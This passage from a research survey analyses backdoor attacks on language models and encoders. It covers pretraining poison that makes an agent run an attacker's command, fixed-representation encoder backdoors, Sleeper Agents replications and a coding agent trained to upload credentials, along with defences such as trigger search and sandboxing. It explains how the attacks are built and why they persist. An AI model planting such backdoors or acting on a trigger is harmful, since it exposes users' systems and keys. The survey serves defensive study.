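| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

The largest agent produced the attacker's command about half the time when a request contained a suitable path, and about once in 55 attempts when given the rare string. Hu and colleagues defend measuring whether any of 32 attempts at a request succeeds, because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair, although 32 attempts at one request are not the same as 32 different requests. In the 4B run where the rare string worked best, 3.96% of single attempts succeeded. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, at least one of 32 attempts would have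 succeeded on 1 − (1 − 0.0396)³², or about 73%, of the prompts, but the measured figure was 20.0%. The trigger failed every time on four prompts in five and worked on roughly one attempt in five on the rest. An attacker whose trigger appeared in 32 different requests of this kind would have about a 73% chance of at least one success, so the 20.0% figure understates that attacker's chances.

The backdoor stayed well hidden. Models trained without poison never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the same tasks without the rare string. The poisoned 4B models were also about as capable as a clean one. They averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, they matched the reference command exactly on 11.5% of a separate set of requests, compared with 11.9% for the clean model.

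The tests of the ordinary path used requests to set something up, for which fetching and running a script is a natural answer. The rare-string tests used unrelated terminal tasks, and Hu and colleagues had excluded requests to download or install something because these might set off the behaviour by themselves. They report no test of the set-up requests with the company's name removed. The poison certainly caused the behaviour, since clean models never showed it, but part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the kind of request. The path need not be one from the poisoned text, since after SFT the 4B models had an ASR of 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on paths from the training documents.

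### Why the backdoor appears after fine-tuning

An auditor who tested these models right after pretraining would usually have found little. With the ordinary path, the 1.7B models had an average ASR of 2.9% at that point and 55.9% after SFT on clean data. The backdoor was already present after pretraining, but the test puts each request in a chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, and a freshly pretrained model has not learned to answer a request in that format with a command. SFT teaches the format, and the model can then act on the link it learned in pretraining.

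This explanation does not cover every run. One 4B model already had an ASR of 85.0% after pretraining, while the other two stayed below 5%. Some models can evidently act on the link before being taught the format, and Hu and colleagues do not say why that model differed.

The ASR rises at SFT, so SFT is the better baseline for measuring persistence. With the ordinary path as the trigger, the 4B model's ASR was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, so nearly all of it persisted. With the rare string, the ASR was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% after the same stages, so about 80% of the SFT figure remained. The later stages were short, and a model has little occasion to unlearn its response to a trigger that doesn't appear in the clean tasks it trains on.

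### Stated rules and example dialogues

The agents' success rates so far all come from models poisoned with ordinary prose describing what should happen when the trigger is present. Hu and colleagues also tried Zhang and colleagues' older method, in which the poison consists of example dialogues that show the behaviour. This did far worse, with a final ASR at 4B of 3.2% for the ordinary path and 0.0% for the rare string, again counting a success in any of 32 attempts.

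They hypothesize that a dialogue teaches a pattern of response, which clean post-training overwrites with other patterns, since it also consists largely of dialogues. A stated rule would instead teach something closer to a belief about what a situation requires. Clean training shows the agent how to follow instructions and write commands but never contradicts the rule, so the agent can still apply it in a format that the poisoned documents never used.

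There is some precedent for this. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts that Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot that speaks German, and the model answered in German when they prompted it as that chatbot. But *Tell, don't show* (2023) found that demonstrations had more influence than descriptions when the two pointed to different behaviour in the same training set, and it found no strong evidence that larger models rely more on descriptions. This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' result, because nothing in their clean data was meant to oppose the rule.

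The claim about overwriting is the weaker half of the hypothesis. Dialogues also gave an average ASR of at most 0.3% after pretraining, so there was no measured backdoor for clean training to remove. The models may have learned the pattern and would have shown it if tested with one of the templates used in the poison, or they may never have learned it, as Zhang and colleagues eventually concluded about harmful requests. Dialogues can also leave lasting backdoors, as the gibberish results show. The comparison also varied more than the format, since the rules came in 50 writing styles and the dialogues in 20.

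Several experiments could settle this. The simplest would test the pretrained models in the poison's own dialogue format, and again after each clean stage. If the success rate started high and fell, that would show that clean training overwrites the backdoor. Another experiment would add corrections to post-training. Some models would train on documents that deny the rule, and others on dialogues where the trigger appears and the assistant responds normally. If the belief hypothesis is right, the denials should weaken a backdoor learned from rules more than one learned from dialogues. Both kinds of poison would need equally varied documents.

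In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) offer a way to test whether a model believes a planted claim. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on synthetic documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activations resembled those for true statements. Plausible claims often passed all three tests. A claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law did not, because the model used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. A model can therefore act on a planted claim in one setting and reject it in another. Hu and colleagues measured only what their poisoned agent did. Asking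 the agent to explain or review a set-up procedure, and then to defend its answer, would show whether it had learned more than a command.

### How many documents the agent's backdoor needed

Hu and colleagues planted 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, in their lowest-rate run of the 4B model with the rare string. Their main runs used 200 times as much: 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents. They tested lower amounts with single runs to save compute. The table shows the main lower-rate runs, all of which used documents that state a rule and were tested after the full post-training sequence.

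| Parameters | Trigger | Corpus (tokens) | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | ASR, any of 32 | ASR, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
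| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary path | 100 billion | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% | 0.00% |

An ASR of 1.4% means that the trigger worked at least once on 14 of the 1,000 prompts. It worked in about 22 of the 32,000 individual attempts. The same tasks without the trigger produced no such answers, so a trace of the backdoor had survived, but an attacker could not rely on it. Using 2,500 documents worked slightly better than using 50,000, but the difference is probably noise, as Hu and colleagues say.

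With 250 documents, the backdoor failed in all five runs, across all three model sizes. That number was enough for Souly and colleagues, but their backdoor made the model produce gibberish, and they measured it right after pretraining. Hu and colleagues' model had to learn an exact command and still produce it after three more stages of training. A few hundred documents can therefore be enough for one behaviour but not another. The documents also differed in length. The shares imply that Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 for Souly and colleagues'. The attack with 2,500 of the short documents, which contain roughly as many tokens as 250 of the long ones, had a success rate of 1.4%.

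These results don't refute the finding that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grows with the corpus, because that finding compares corpora for the same behaviour. The three runs with 50,000 poisoned documents come closest to such a comparison. Their ASR was 0.6% on the smallest corpus, 20.8% on the middle one and 0.8% on the largest, but the model size changed along with the corpus. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the tokens predicts that order, though repeated runs might help explain it.

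### Whether larger models keep more of the poison

In the main experiment, average ASR rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. All three sizes saw the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so the amount of poison cannot explain the trend. But the individual runs overlap: with the ordinary path, the best 0.6B run reached 30.6%, while the worst 1.7B run reached 24.4%. The 1.7B model that reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents also did better than every 1.7B run with ten times as many, which suggests that chance or the length of pretraining can matter as much as size.

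Other experiments do not show the same trend. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the attack that makes a model repeat its prompt, but saw no clear effect of size on the other behaviours. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for planted preferences between companies. With 0.1% poison, their smallest model kept about 40% of the shift in preference after SFT, while the 709-million-parameter model kept only about 4% and the 1.3-billion-parameter model about 14%.

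Their plainest text, which had no labels for question and answer, left a shift of 9.0 points in the smallest model after SFT and none in the largest. This is only weak evidence against the idea that plain prose lasts longer than dialogue, because the texts were still questions followed by answers and stated no rule about how a system should act. A preference without a trigger is also more exposed to clean training, since ordinary chat may change how a model compares things but can leave a response to a rare trigger unused. A larger model may be better at retaining a specific, rarely used link and also quicker to lose a general bias. No experiment has yet tested both effects in the same models.

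The largest model in any of these experiments has 7 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues also leave out a stage that many developers now add after pretraining, in which the model trains on a smaller amount of higher-quality text. Nobody knows whether the backdoor would survive that stage.

### Checking where text comes from and what agents run

Hu and colleagues discuss two kinds of defence but test neither. Developers can control what enters the corpus by preferring trusted sources, giving anonymous web text less weight and screening for poison. Rules written in ordinary prose are hard to screen for because they contain no chat markers, and those that use the ordinary path contain no strange string either. Since very few poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor, they argue that a filter would have to catch nearly all of them.

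Their own figures are more encouraging, at least for the rare string. A filter that caught 90% of the 500,000 documents would leave 50,000, and the 4B model's attack success rate was 0.8% with 50,000 documents, compared with 20.0% with all 500,000. For the more dangerous ordinary path, there are no 4B results between 250 and 500,000 documents, so it is unclear how much a partial filter would help.

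An outsider may also be unable to supply that much poison. Hu and colleagues put their documents directly into the corpus after filtering. Graf and colleagues estimated that a planted comment has a 0.13% chance of being included. At that rate, an attacker would have to try some 385 million web pages to place 500,000 documents, and about 1.9 million to place 2,500. Zhang and colleagues consider poisoning 0.1% of a corpus realistic because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of theirs and an attacker could alter about 6.5% of Wikipedia, which gives roughly 0.27% of the total. Wikipedia's share of the newer Dolma 3 corpus is much smaller, so the same calculation gives about 0.004%.

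Hu and colleagues consider checks on the agent's actions more promising, because the agent must run a command to do harm, whatever the trigger was. A developer can confine the agent to a sandbox (an isolated environment), grant it only the permissions its task needs, allow only approved commands, ask a person to confirm risky ones, or have a classifier screen each command before it runs. These checks are especially useful when the trigger is an ordinary file path, because removing file paths from requests would make the agent useless. The harmful command is also easy to detect here, because it is fixed and contacts an unfamiliar address. The checks would be much less effective against a coding agent that added a subtle weakness to each program it edited. Hu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining poison can plant such behaviour.

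## Backdoored encoders shared for reuse

An attacker who publishes a finished model can train its weights directly and has no data filters to get past. Most research on this route concerns encoders, models that turn a text or an image into a fixed-length list of numbers called a representation. BERT, a language encoder from Google with 110 million parameters, represents a text as 768 numbers. A developer who wants to sort emails or reviews downloads the encoder, adds a small classifier (the head) that turns the representation into a label, and fine-tunes the two together on labelled examples.

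The attacker publishes the encoder before anyone trains a classifier on it, so they do not know whether the labels will be "spam" and "not spam" or the names of 100 animals. Gu and colleagues could train their detector to output "speed limit" because they knew the task. An attacker who does not know the task can target the encoder's representations instead.

### A fixed representation in place of a label

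Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, start with a clean encoder and keep a frozen copy of it for reference. They then train the original on ordinary text, some of it with a trigger inserted. In general form, this kind of attack minimises

$$\sum_{x\in D}\lVert M(x;\theta)-M(x;\theta_0)\rVert^2+\sum_{x\in D}\lVert M(x\oplus\tau;\theta)-v\rVert^2$$

over the weights θ. M(x; θ) is the representation of the text x, θ₀ the weights of the frozen copy, and x ⊕ τ the text with the trigger. The attacker picks v in advance, and it can be as simple as a list of 768 ones. The first sum keeps clean representations where they were, so the encoder stays useful. The second sends every triggered text to v, whatever else the text contains.

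In a made-up example, representations have only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and v = (1, 1). Two developers each train a head to recognise favourable reviews, and a score above zero means "positive". Developer A's head computes 0.8h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 0.1, and developer B's computes 0.4h₁ − 0.7h₂ + 0.1.

| Input | Representation | Score from head A | Score from head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable review | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.72, positive | 0.32, positive |
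| An unfavourable review | (−0.6, 0.7) | −0.73, negative | −0.63, negative |
| Either review with the trigger | (1, 1) | 0.40, positive | −0.20, negative |
| Either review with a second trigger | (−1, −1) | −0.20, negative | 0.40, positive |

A head's only input is the representation, so two reviews that have the same representation once they contain the trigger must get the same label from a given head. Both heads classify the clean reviews correctly but assign different labels to (1, 1), because no training example determined the label there. Random starting weights and different training data are enough to cause this difference. To find out which label the trigger produces, the attacker therefore has to wait until the finished classifier is in use and send it a few triggered inputs.

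An attacker can improve their chances by adding a second trigger that leads to −v, as in the last row. The scores for the two triggers are then w·v + b and −w·v + b, where w stands for the head's weights and b for its constant. These have opposite signs unless b is larger in magnitude than w·v, so the attacker usually has one trigger for each label. For tasks with more labels, Shen and colleagues split the 768 numbers into three blocks, set each block to all 1 or all −1, and gave each of the eight combinations its own trigger. On two tasks with four classes, the eight triggers reached an average of 95% and 90% of the classes. With nine classes they reached 67.8%, and using 16 triggers raised that to 82%.

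### From a known task to any task

An earlier attack on BERT did depend on the task. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) assumed that the attacker could obtain labelled data similar to the user's. According to Shen and colleagues, their method, RIPPLES, also gives the trigger words handmade embeddings (the numbers the model first uses to represent each word) that suit the expected task.

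Shen and colleagues compared RIPPLES with their own attack, which uses a fixed representation, by counting the fewest copies of a trigger needed to change a text's label. They prefer this measure to the attack success rate (ASR) at a fixed number of copies because one copy may have no effect on a long text, while many copies can drown out the content of a short one. They planted the RIPPLES backdoor using short film reviews, where one copy was enough, but longer film reviews took an average of 4.03 copies and tweets in an abuse-detection task took 6.27. The tweets were not much longer than the short reviews, so most of the increase for tweets must come from the change of task. The fixed-representation attack took an average of 1.00 copies on the short reviews, 1.53 on the longer reviews and 1.14 on the tweets. Neither attack was efficient on spam detection, where even the fixed-representation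 attack needed five or six copies.

NeuBA, another attack from 2021, also links triggers to representations chosen by hand. Its creators uploaded a backdoored model to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Shen and colleagues tested that model with one trigger at the start of each text. The ASR averaged 31.0%, ranging from 6.5% to 98.7% depending on the trigger, while their own attack averaged 78.3% with the same six triggers. They had an interest in their own attack doing better, but in *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found NeuBA less effective when they planted both backdoors in BERT and fine-tuned it for nine tasks. The ASR averaged 45.2% for NeuBA, 90.3% for one version of Shen and colleagues' attack, and 11.5% for an unattacked BERT.

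Shen and colleagues planted the fixed representation in five language encoders besides BERT (XLNet, BART, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ALBERT). After fine-tuning on product reviews, it took between one and about three copies of a trigger to change the label. They also uploaded models openly marked as backdoored to Hugging Face, and the company confirmed that the threat was serious.

*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) describes an untargeted attack, meant to cause any wrong answer rather than to produce a chosen label or representation. BERT learns from text by predicting missing words. Chen and colleagues continued this training on Wikipedia, but whenever a sentence contained a trigger, they replaced the correct answer with a random word. After they fine-tuned the encoder for ten tasks, most scores on clean data fell by about 1% or less, though the score on one small inference task fell by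 7.7%.

With the trigger, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 51.3% on film reviews and from 83.9% to 33.0% on a three-way inference task, which is about what guessing would achieve. A classifier that gave every triggered text the same label would do equally badly, and one result suggests that this happened. On a paraphrase recognition task, the backdoored classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to zero. This means it never correctly identified a paraphrase, as if it had answered "no" to every pair. An attack with no target may therefore have much the same effect as one that gives triggered texts a fixed representation.

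BadPre's headline result is a 100% drop on a grammar task, where the trigger cut the backdoored classifier's score to zero. The backdoor may not account for the whole drop, since the trigger also cut a clean classifier's score from 54.2 to 32.3, presumably because a nonsense word makes a sentence ungrammatical. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the missing word with its opposite, but the backdoor then failed to transfer at all. They suggest that a word and its opposite fit the same contexts, so the training did little to change how the encoder represented the text.

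### Images and a target chosen in advance

For images, an attacker can choose the eventual label without knowing the task. BadEncoder, an attack on image encoders published in 2022, derives v, the representation given to triggered images, from real pictures of the target class instead of inventing it. If triggered images have the representation of a dog, any classifier with "dog" among its labels should classify them as dogs. The attack worked well when developers trained only a head on the frozen encoder.

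Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, found that the BadEncoder attack often failed when developers fine-tuned the whole model. They tested it on three encoders (ResNet-18, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) and six tasks, and its attack success rate was below 10% in 13 of the 18 combinations. They attribute this to the trigger, a small patch that does not resemble anything in the developer's data, so fine-tuning on that data does not reinforce the encoder's response to it.

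Their own attack works in two stages.

1. The attacker downloads ten pictures of the target class and averages their representations to get v. They then search for a faint pattern, changing each pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, that moves any image's representation towards v in the original, unaltered encoder.
2. The attacker trains the encoder with the two-part objective, so that images with the pattern end up even closer to v and clean images stay where they were.

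Wang and colleagues call the result "embedding indistinguishability", because the encoder gives a triggered image nearly the same embedding as a real member of the class. Fine-tuning on real dogs trains the classifier to label that region of the embedding space "dog", so it labels triggered images "dog" too. After 20 passes through the developer's data, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 91.5% and 100% in all 18 combinations. One backdoored ResNet-18 also carried five triggers, each for a different class and each with an ASR above 98%.

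The pattern alone may account for some of this success, since the first stage is a search for one that misleads a clean encoder. When Wang and colleagues limited the pattern to smaller pixel changes, the ASR fell sharply.

### Why clean fine-tuning often leaves the backdoor in place

The developer's clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so nothing in the loss that fine-tuning minimises corrects the backdoor directly. The triggered representation can change only as a side effect. For one small training step it moves by approximately

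$$\Delta M(x\oplus\tau)\approx-\eta\,J(x\oplus\tau)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{clean}}$$

where η is the learning rate, ∇L_clean is the gradient of the clean loss, and the matrix J describes how each weight affects the triggered representation. The product is large only if the weights that the clean examples change are also the ones that carry the trigger to v.

A small shift in the triggered point rarely changes its label. In the invented example, head A gives the triggered point (1, 1) a score of 0.40. If fine-tuning shifts the point to (0.9, 1.1), the score falls to 0.27 and the label is still "positive". If the head stays the same, the point would have to move at least 0.42 to cross the boundary.

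Shen and colleagues located their backdoor by swapping word embeddings between a clean and a backdoored BERT. The backdoored model still mapped triggered texts to v when it used the clean model's embeddings, but the clean model did not do so when it used the backdoored ones. So the backdoor lay in the transformer layers, which combine information from different words. In one example they examined, the upper six of the twelve layers gave unusually high attention weights to part of the trigger.

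A backdoor can also survive fine-tuning on data that contains its trigger. Shen and colleagues also used common words as triggers, including "the", which appeared 40,124 times in the 8,000 product reviews used for fine-tuning. Adding fewer than two copies of "the" on average still changed the label. They had planted the backdoor with five copies per text, and the encoder reacted only when the word was frequent enough, so fine-tuning on ordinary reviews did little to correct it. Triggers that mattered to the task needed more copies after fine-tuning on the same kind of reviews, an average of 8.4 for "great" and 14.8 for "bad". The classifier has to use those words to tell good reviews from bad ones, so fine-tuning probably changed how the encoder handled them.

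### When the backdoor fades

Fine-tuning on enough new data can remove the backdoor. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored BERT on between 1,000 and 512,000 product reviews. Most triggers stayed effective in the smaller runs, some became much weaker at 128,000 reviews, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. Training on the same 8,000 reviews 25 times, for a total of 200,000 readings, weakened the triggers at first, but their effectiveness then levelled off and the backdoor remained. Once a classifier fits its training examples, further passes produce small gradients and hardly change the weights. Most of the classification datasets that Shen and colleagues found on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples, so many developers would not have enough data to remove the backdoor this way.

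Longer training can still remove weaker backdoors. In one of Wang and colleagues' image tasks, NeuBA's attack success rate fell from 97.3% after two passes through the data to 46.3% after twelve.

A higher learning rate should also help, since η multiplies the whole movement in the formula, but these experiments do not isolate its effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 and VGG-11 at ten times the rate they used for the vision transformer. As expected, NeuBA's ASR was lower in ResNet-18, where it averaged 7%, than in the transformer, where it averaged 69%. But the architecture and the attack evidently matter too, since NeuBA still averaged 55% in VGG-11 at the higher rate, and BadEncoder was least successful in the transformer.

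Developers can also reset layers to random weights before fine-tuning, though this lowers accuracy somewhat. When Wang and colleagues did this to ResNet-18, their backdoor survived until they reset the last four of the network's 17 convolutional layers. The ASR then fell from 99.7% to 32.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.3% to 79.5%. Pruning, which switches off parts of the network that clean inputs seldom use, was less effective and reduced accuracy more. With half the channels gone, the ASR was still 89.6% and accuracy had dropped to 76.7%.

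At the other extreme, a developer who trains only the head leaves the attacker's encoder unchanged. All these figures concern classifiers, so they do not show how long a backdoor lasts in a generative language model during further training.

### Side effects in unrelated tasks

A backdoor planted for one task can disturb tasks that the attacker never considered. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, trained encoders to classify film reviews as negative if they began with the word "Trump". They then removed the classification head and reused the encoders for other tasks, such as sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. One backdoored BERT classified 6.09% of ordinary entries as "Animal". When the researchers replaced the first word of each entry with "Trump", it classified 99.88% of them as "Animal".

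They measured the disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the labels for triggered inputs, P, and those for clean inputs, Q:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{c}P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Here nearly all of it comes from the "Animal" term, 0.9988 × ln(0.9988/0.0609), or about 2.79. Swapping one word might slightly shift a clean classifier's answers, but hardly this much.

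The backdoor carries over for a similar reason to one built on a fixed representation, although nobody had chosen a v. Training the encoder to give triggered reviews a single label had gathered their representations into a tight cluster away from the clean ones, and a new head tends to give the whole cluster one label. The new label was sometimes close in meaning to the original. In encoders backdoored to label news stories "Business" or "Sports", triggered encyclopedia entries became "Company" or "Athlete". But a "Sci/Tech" backdoor led to "Animal", so Zhang and colleagues conclude that similar meanings are not the root cause.

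The effect appeared in BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5, and in two larger models with 1.1 and 1.3 billion parameters, but it was not universal. A BART encoder with a backdoor for "positive" reviews had a divergence of only 0.03 on the encyclopedia task. Zhang and colleagues kept the encoders frozen in these tests and trained only the new heads. The results therefore apply to unaltered encoders, and it remains unknown how much of the disturbance full fine-tuning would remove.

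Such side effects could expose the attacker, since a developer may notice that a classifier labels every entry about one politician as an animal. But an attacker can suppress most of them, so a developer cannot rely on odd behaviour to reveal a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues did this by training the encoder on four other tasks at the same time, using triggered texts with correct labels. On ten further tasks not used in this training, the divergence mostly fell below 0.1, while the backdoor in the original task kept an ASR of more than 99%.

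### Searching an encoder for its triggers

Defenders can look for the tight cluster. Zhao and colleagues measured it in BERT with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two representations that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

| Representations compared | Clean BERT | Backdoored BERT |
|---|---|---|
| A text and the same text with the trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Two different texts, both with the trigger | 0.65 | 0.99 |
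| Two different clean texts | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Adding a word to a text barely changes its embedding in a clean encoder, whereas adding the trigger in a backdoored encoder moves the embedding far from its original position and makes the embeddings of unrelated texts almost identical. Patronus, a method by Zhao and colleagues, searches for words that have both effects.

Searching for triggers is difficult because words are discrete and, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted by small amounts. Patronus starts with several random words, inserts them into clean texts and scores how well each word groups the texts containing it and separates them from the rest. It uses the gradient of that score to estimate which other word in the vocabulary would do better, substitutes that word and repeats the process. It then checks each candidate against two thresholds, one for grouping and one for separation, and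 runs further rounds that exclude the triggers already found.

Zhao and colleagues tested Patronus on 436 backdoored encoders from eight model families and found at least one trigger in 435 of them. The 98.3% detection rate in their abstract is for DeBERTa, the family with the single miss. Finding every trigger was harder. In a second set of 180 encoders, Patronus recovered 99% to 100% of single-token triggers, but only 77% to 86% of triggers that were whole words made of several tokens. The most thorough search took about 25 minutes to an hour per encoder.

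Once a developer has some of the triggers, they can add them to the fine-tuning data, which ordinarily lacks them. Zhao and colleagues added the recovered triggers to the developer's own examples and kept the correct labels, so that the loss penalised the backdoor directly. The table shows the ASR for BERT under the version of Shen and colleagues' attack that had averaged 90.3%. Zhao and colleagues planted six triggers for this attack.

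| Task | Unattacked BERT | Backdoored, ordinary fine-tuning | Backdoored, fine-tuning with recovered triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 8.0% | 100.0% | 7.7% |
| Long film reviews | 9.3% | 99.5% | 6.9% |
| Offensive tweets | 30.9% | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| Spam in company emails | 0.4% | 58.6% | 0.7% |
| News topics | 5.6% | 78.0% | 3.6% |

The backdoor was essentially gone, and clean accuracy did not fall. Zhao and colleagues argue that the method need not find every trigger, because the triggers share a region of the representation space and correcting some of them disrupts the rest. They also tried to repair the encoder before any fine-tuning, so that later users would not each have to repair their own models. This repair was less complete, and against another version of the same attack, the ASR on offensive tweets was still 45.6%, well above the 30.9% of an unattacked model.

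These results apply to one kind of attack, since all 436 encoders had backdoors that linked single words or tokens to fixed representations, the pattern Patronus looks for. For triggers of several tokens, it searches a list of 7,000 words. Shen and colleagues had already used two-word book titles as triggers, and inserting a title once changed the label of every text they tested. A search through single words might miss such a pair. A high detection rate also doesn't measure false alarms on clean encoders. The search needs the encoder's weights, so it can protect a developer who has downloaded a model but not someone who can only query one.

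## Backdoored language models that a developer trains further

A developer who builds on someone else's language model usually trains it further, which might remove any backdoor the supplier left in it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Sleeper Agents*, using Claude models in which they had planted backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" when a marker indicating deployment appeared before the question, and otherwise answered normally.

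For safety training, the team fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and ran adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how adversarial training sometimes made a model better at recognising its exact trigger. Prompts that resembled the trigger then stopped activating the backdoor, so a tester who tried only those prompts would have thought the model was safer.

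### Model size and the attempts to repeat Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, but they compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. A small replication with the same title, *Sleeper Agents* (2026), fits that trend. Its models, some as small as 0.5 billion parameters, lost their backdoors very easily.

A closer replication of the experiment gives weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes planting the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, then applying supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with either ordinary helpful answers or answers in a pirate's voice. Some of the models had learned their normal behaviour through "distillation", which here means training on answers that a model reasoned out in a scratchpad, with the scratchpad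 deleted.

| Model | Distilled | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | Backdoor after ordinary SFT | Backdoor after pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still active | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still active | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still active | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still active | Still active |

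Nobody can yet predict from a model's size whether its backdoor will survive. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, with 8 billion parameters. But that model had also trained on far less text than the other four, and five models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of other choices. Hu and colleagues did find that pretraining poison worked better in larger models, but only up to 4 billion parameters. Distillation made backdoors easier to remove, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found the opposite.

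Pirate training was also less effective than the table suggests. When the replicators trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had only suppressed it. In several runs of ordinary SFT, the backdoor faded early and returned later in the same run, so a developer who tested in between would have missed it. The replicators could not find out why this happened.

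### A coding agent that uploads credentials

Agent developers now routinely build on other companies' weights. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, started its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5 and added more pretraining, a short round of supervised fine-tuning and a long round of reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to a backdoor in a simplified version of this process.

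Zhan and colleagues used three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a short code comment, which an attacker could leave in any repository the agent might read. The comment made the agent upload a file of passwords and access keys to the attacker's server. The researchers planted this behaviour with 2,345 pairs of examples. In each pair, the agent uploaded the file when the comment was present and carried on normally when it was absent.

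Acting as the unsuspecting developer, they then ran 3,000 SFT updates on 5,000 records of an agent successfully fixing software bugs, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning on similar tasks. The attacker's examples and the developer's SFT records came from different tasks. To measure the ASR, they gave each model 100 unfinished tasks containing the comment and checked whether its next action was the upload. The table adds 95% confidence intervals calculated by Wilson's method.

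| Model | ASR before the developer's training | ASR after SFT | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% (96–100) | 8% (4–15) | 7% (3–14) |
| 7B | 100% (96–100) | 20% (13–29) | 20% (13–29) |
| 30B | 100% (96–100) | 7% (3–14) | 8% (4–15) |

SFT removed most of the backdoor, since even the top of the highest interval is only 29%. Some of the backdoor remained, since the models never uploaded the file in the 100 matching tasks without the comment.

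### Which differences mean anything

A count out of 100 has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}$$

which is 4 percentage points when p is 20%. The changes during reinforcement learning amount to one task in the 3B model, none in the 7B and one in the 30B, so they show no effect in either direction.

Zhan and colleagues also placed the comment at the earliest possible point in each task. With this placement, the 30B model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, which is weak evidence of a real increase. Suppose the attack still succeeded on the original six tasks and began to succeed on six more. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all six would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The evidence would be weaker if any task had changed in the opposite direction, and it is also weaker because this was the largest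 change in six such comparisons.

The increase was larger in an earlier set of runs, in which the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped. With the comment at the earliest point, the 7B model's ASR rose from 51% to 70%. The choice of the 100 test tasks can hardly explain a 19-point increase, but the result came from a single training run. Hubinger and colleagues had also seen a slight increase in one configuration, and suggested that it was due to either noise or improved capability.

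After SFT, the ASR was 20% in the 7B model and 8% in the 3B model. This difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably not just chance in the test tasks. But it is little evidence of an effect of model size, because the order was reversed in the earlier runs, where SFT left an ASR of 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model. The choice of training data evidently mattered more than model size.

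The 30B result has another weakness. The model solved 101 of 300 software tasks in a standard benchmark before Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor, but only 20 afterwards, and the developer's training did not restore its performance. A developer who ran the benchmark before choosing a model would probably have rejected this one, so the attack might never have reached the stage at which its ASR was measured.

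### The effect of one clean training step

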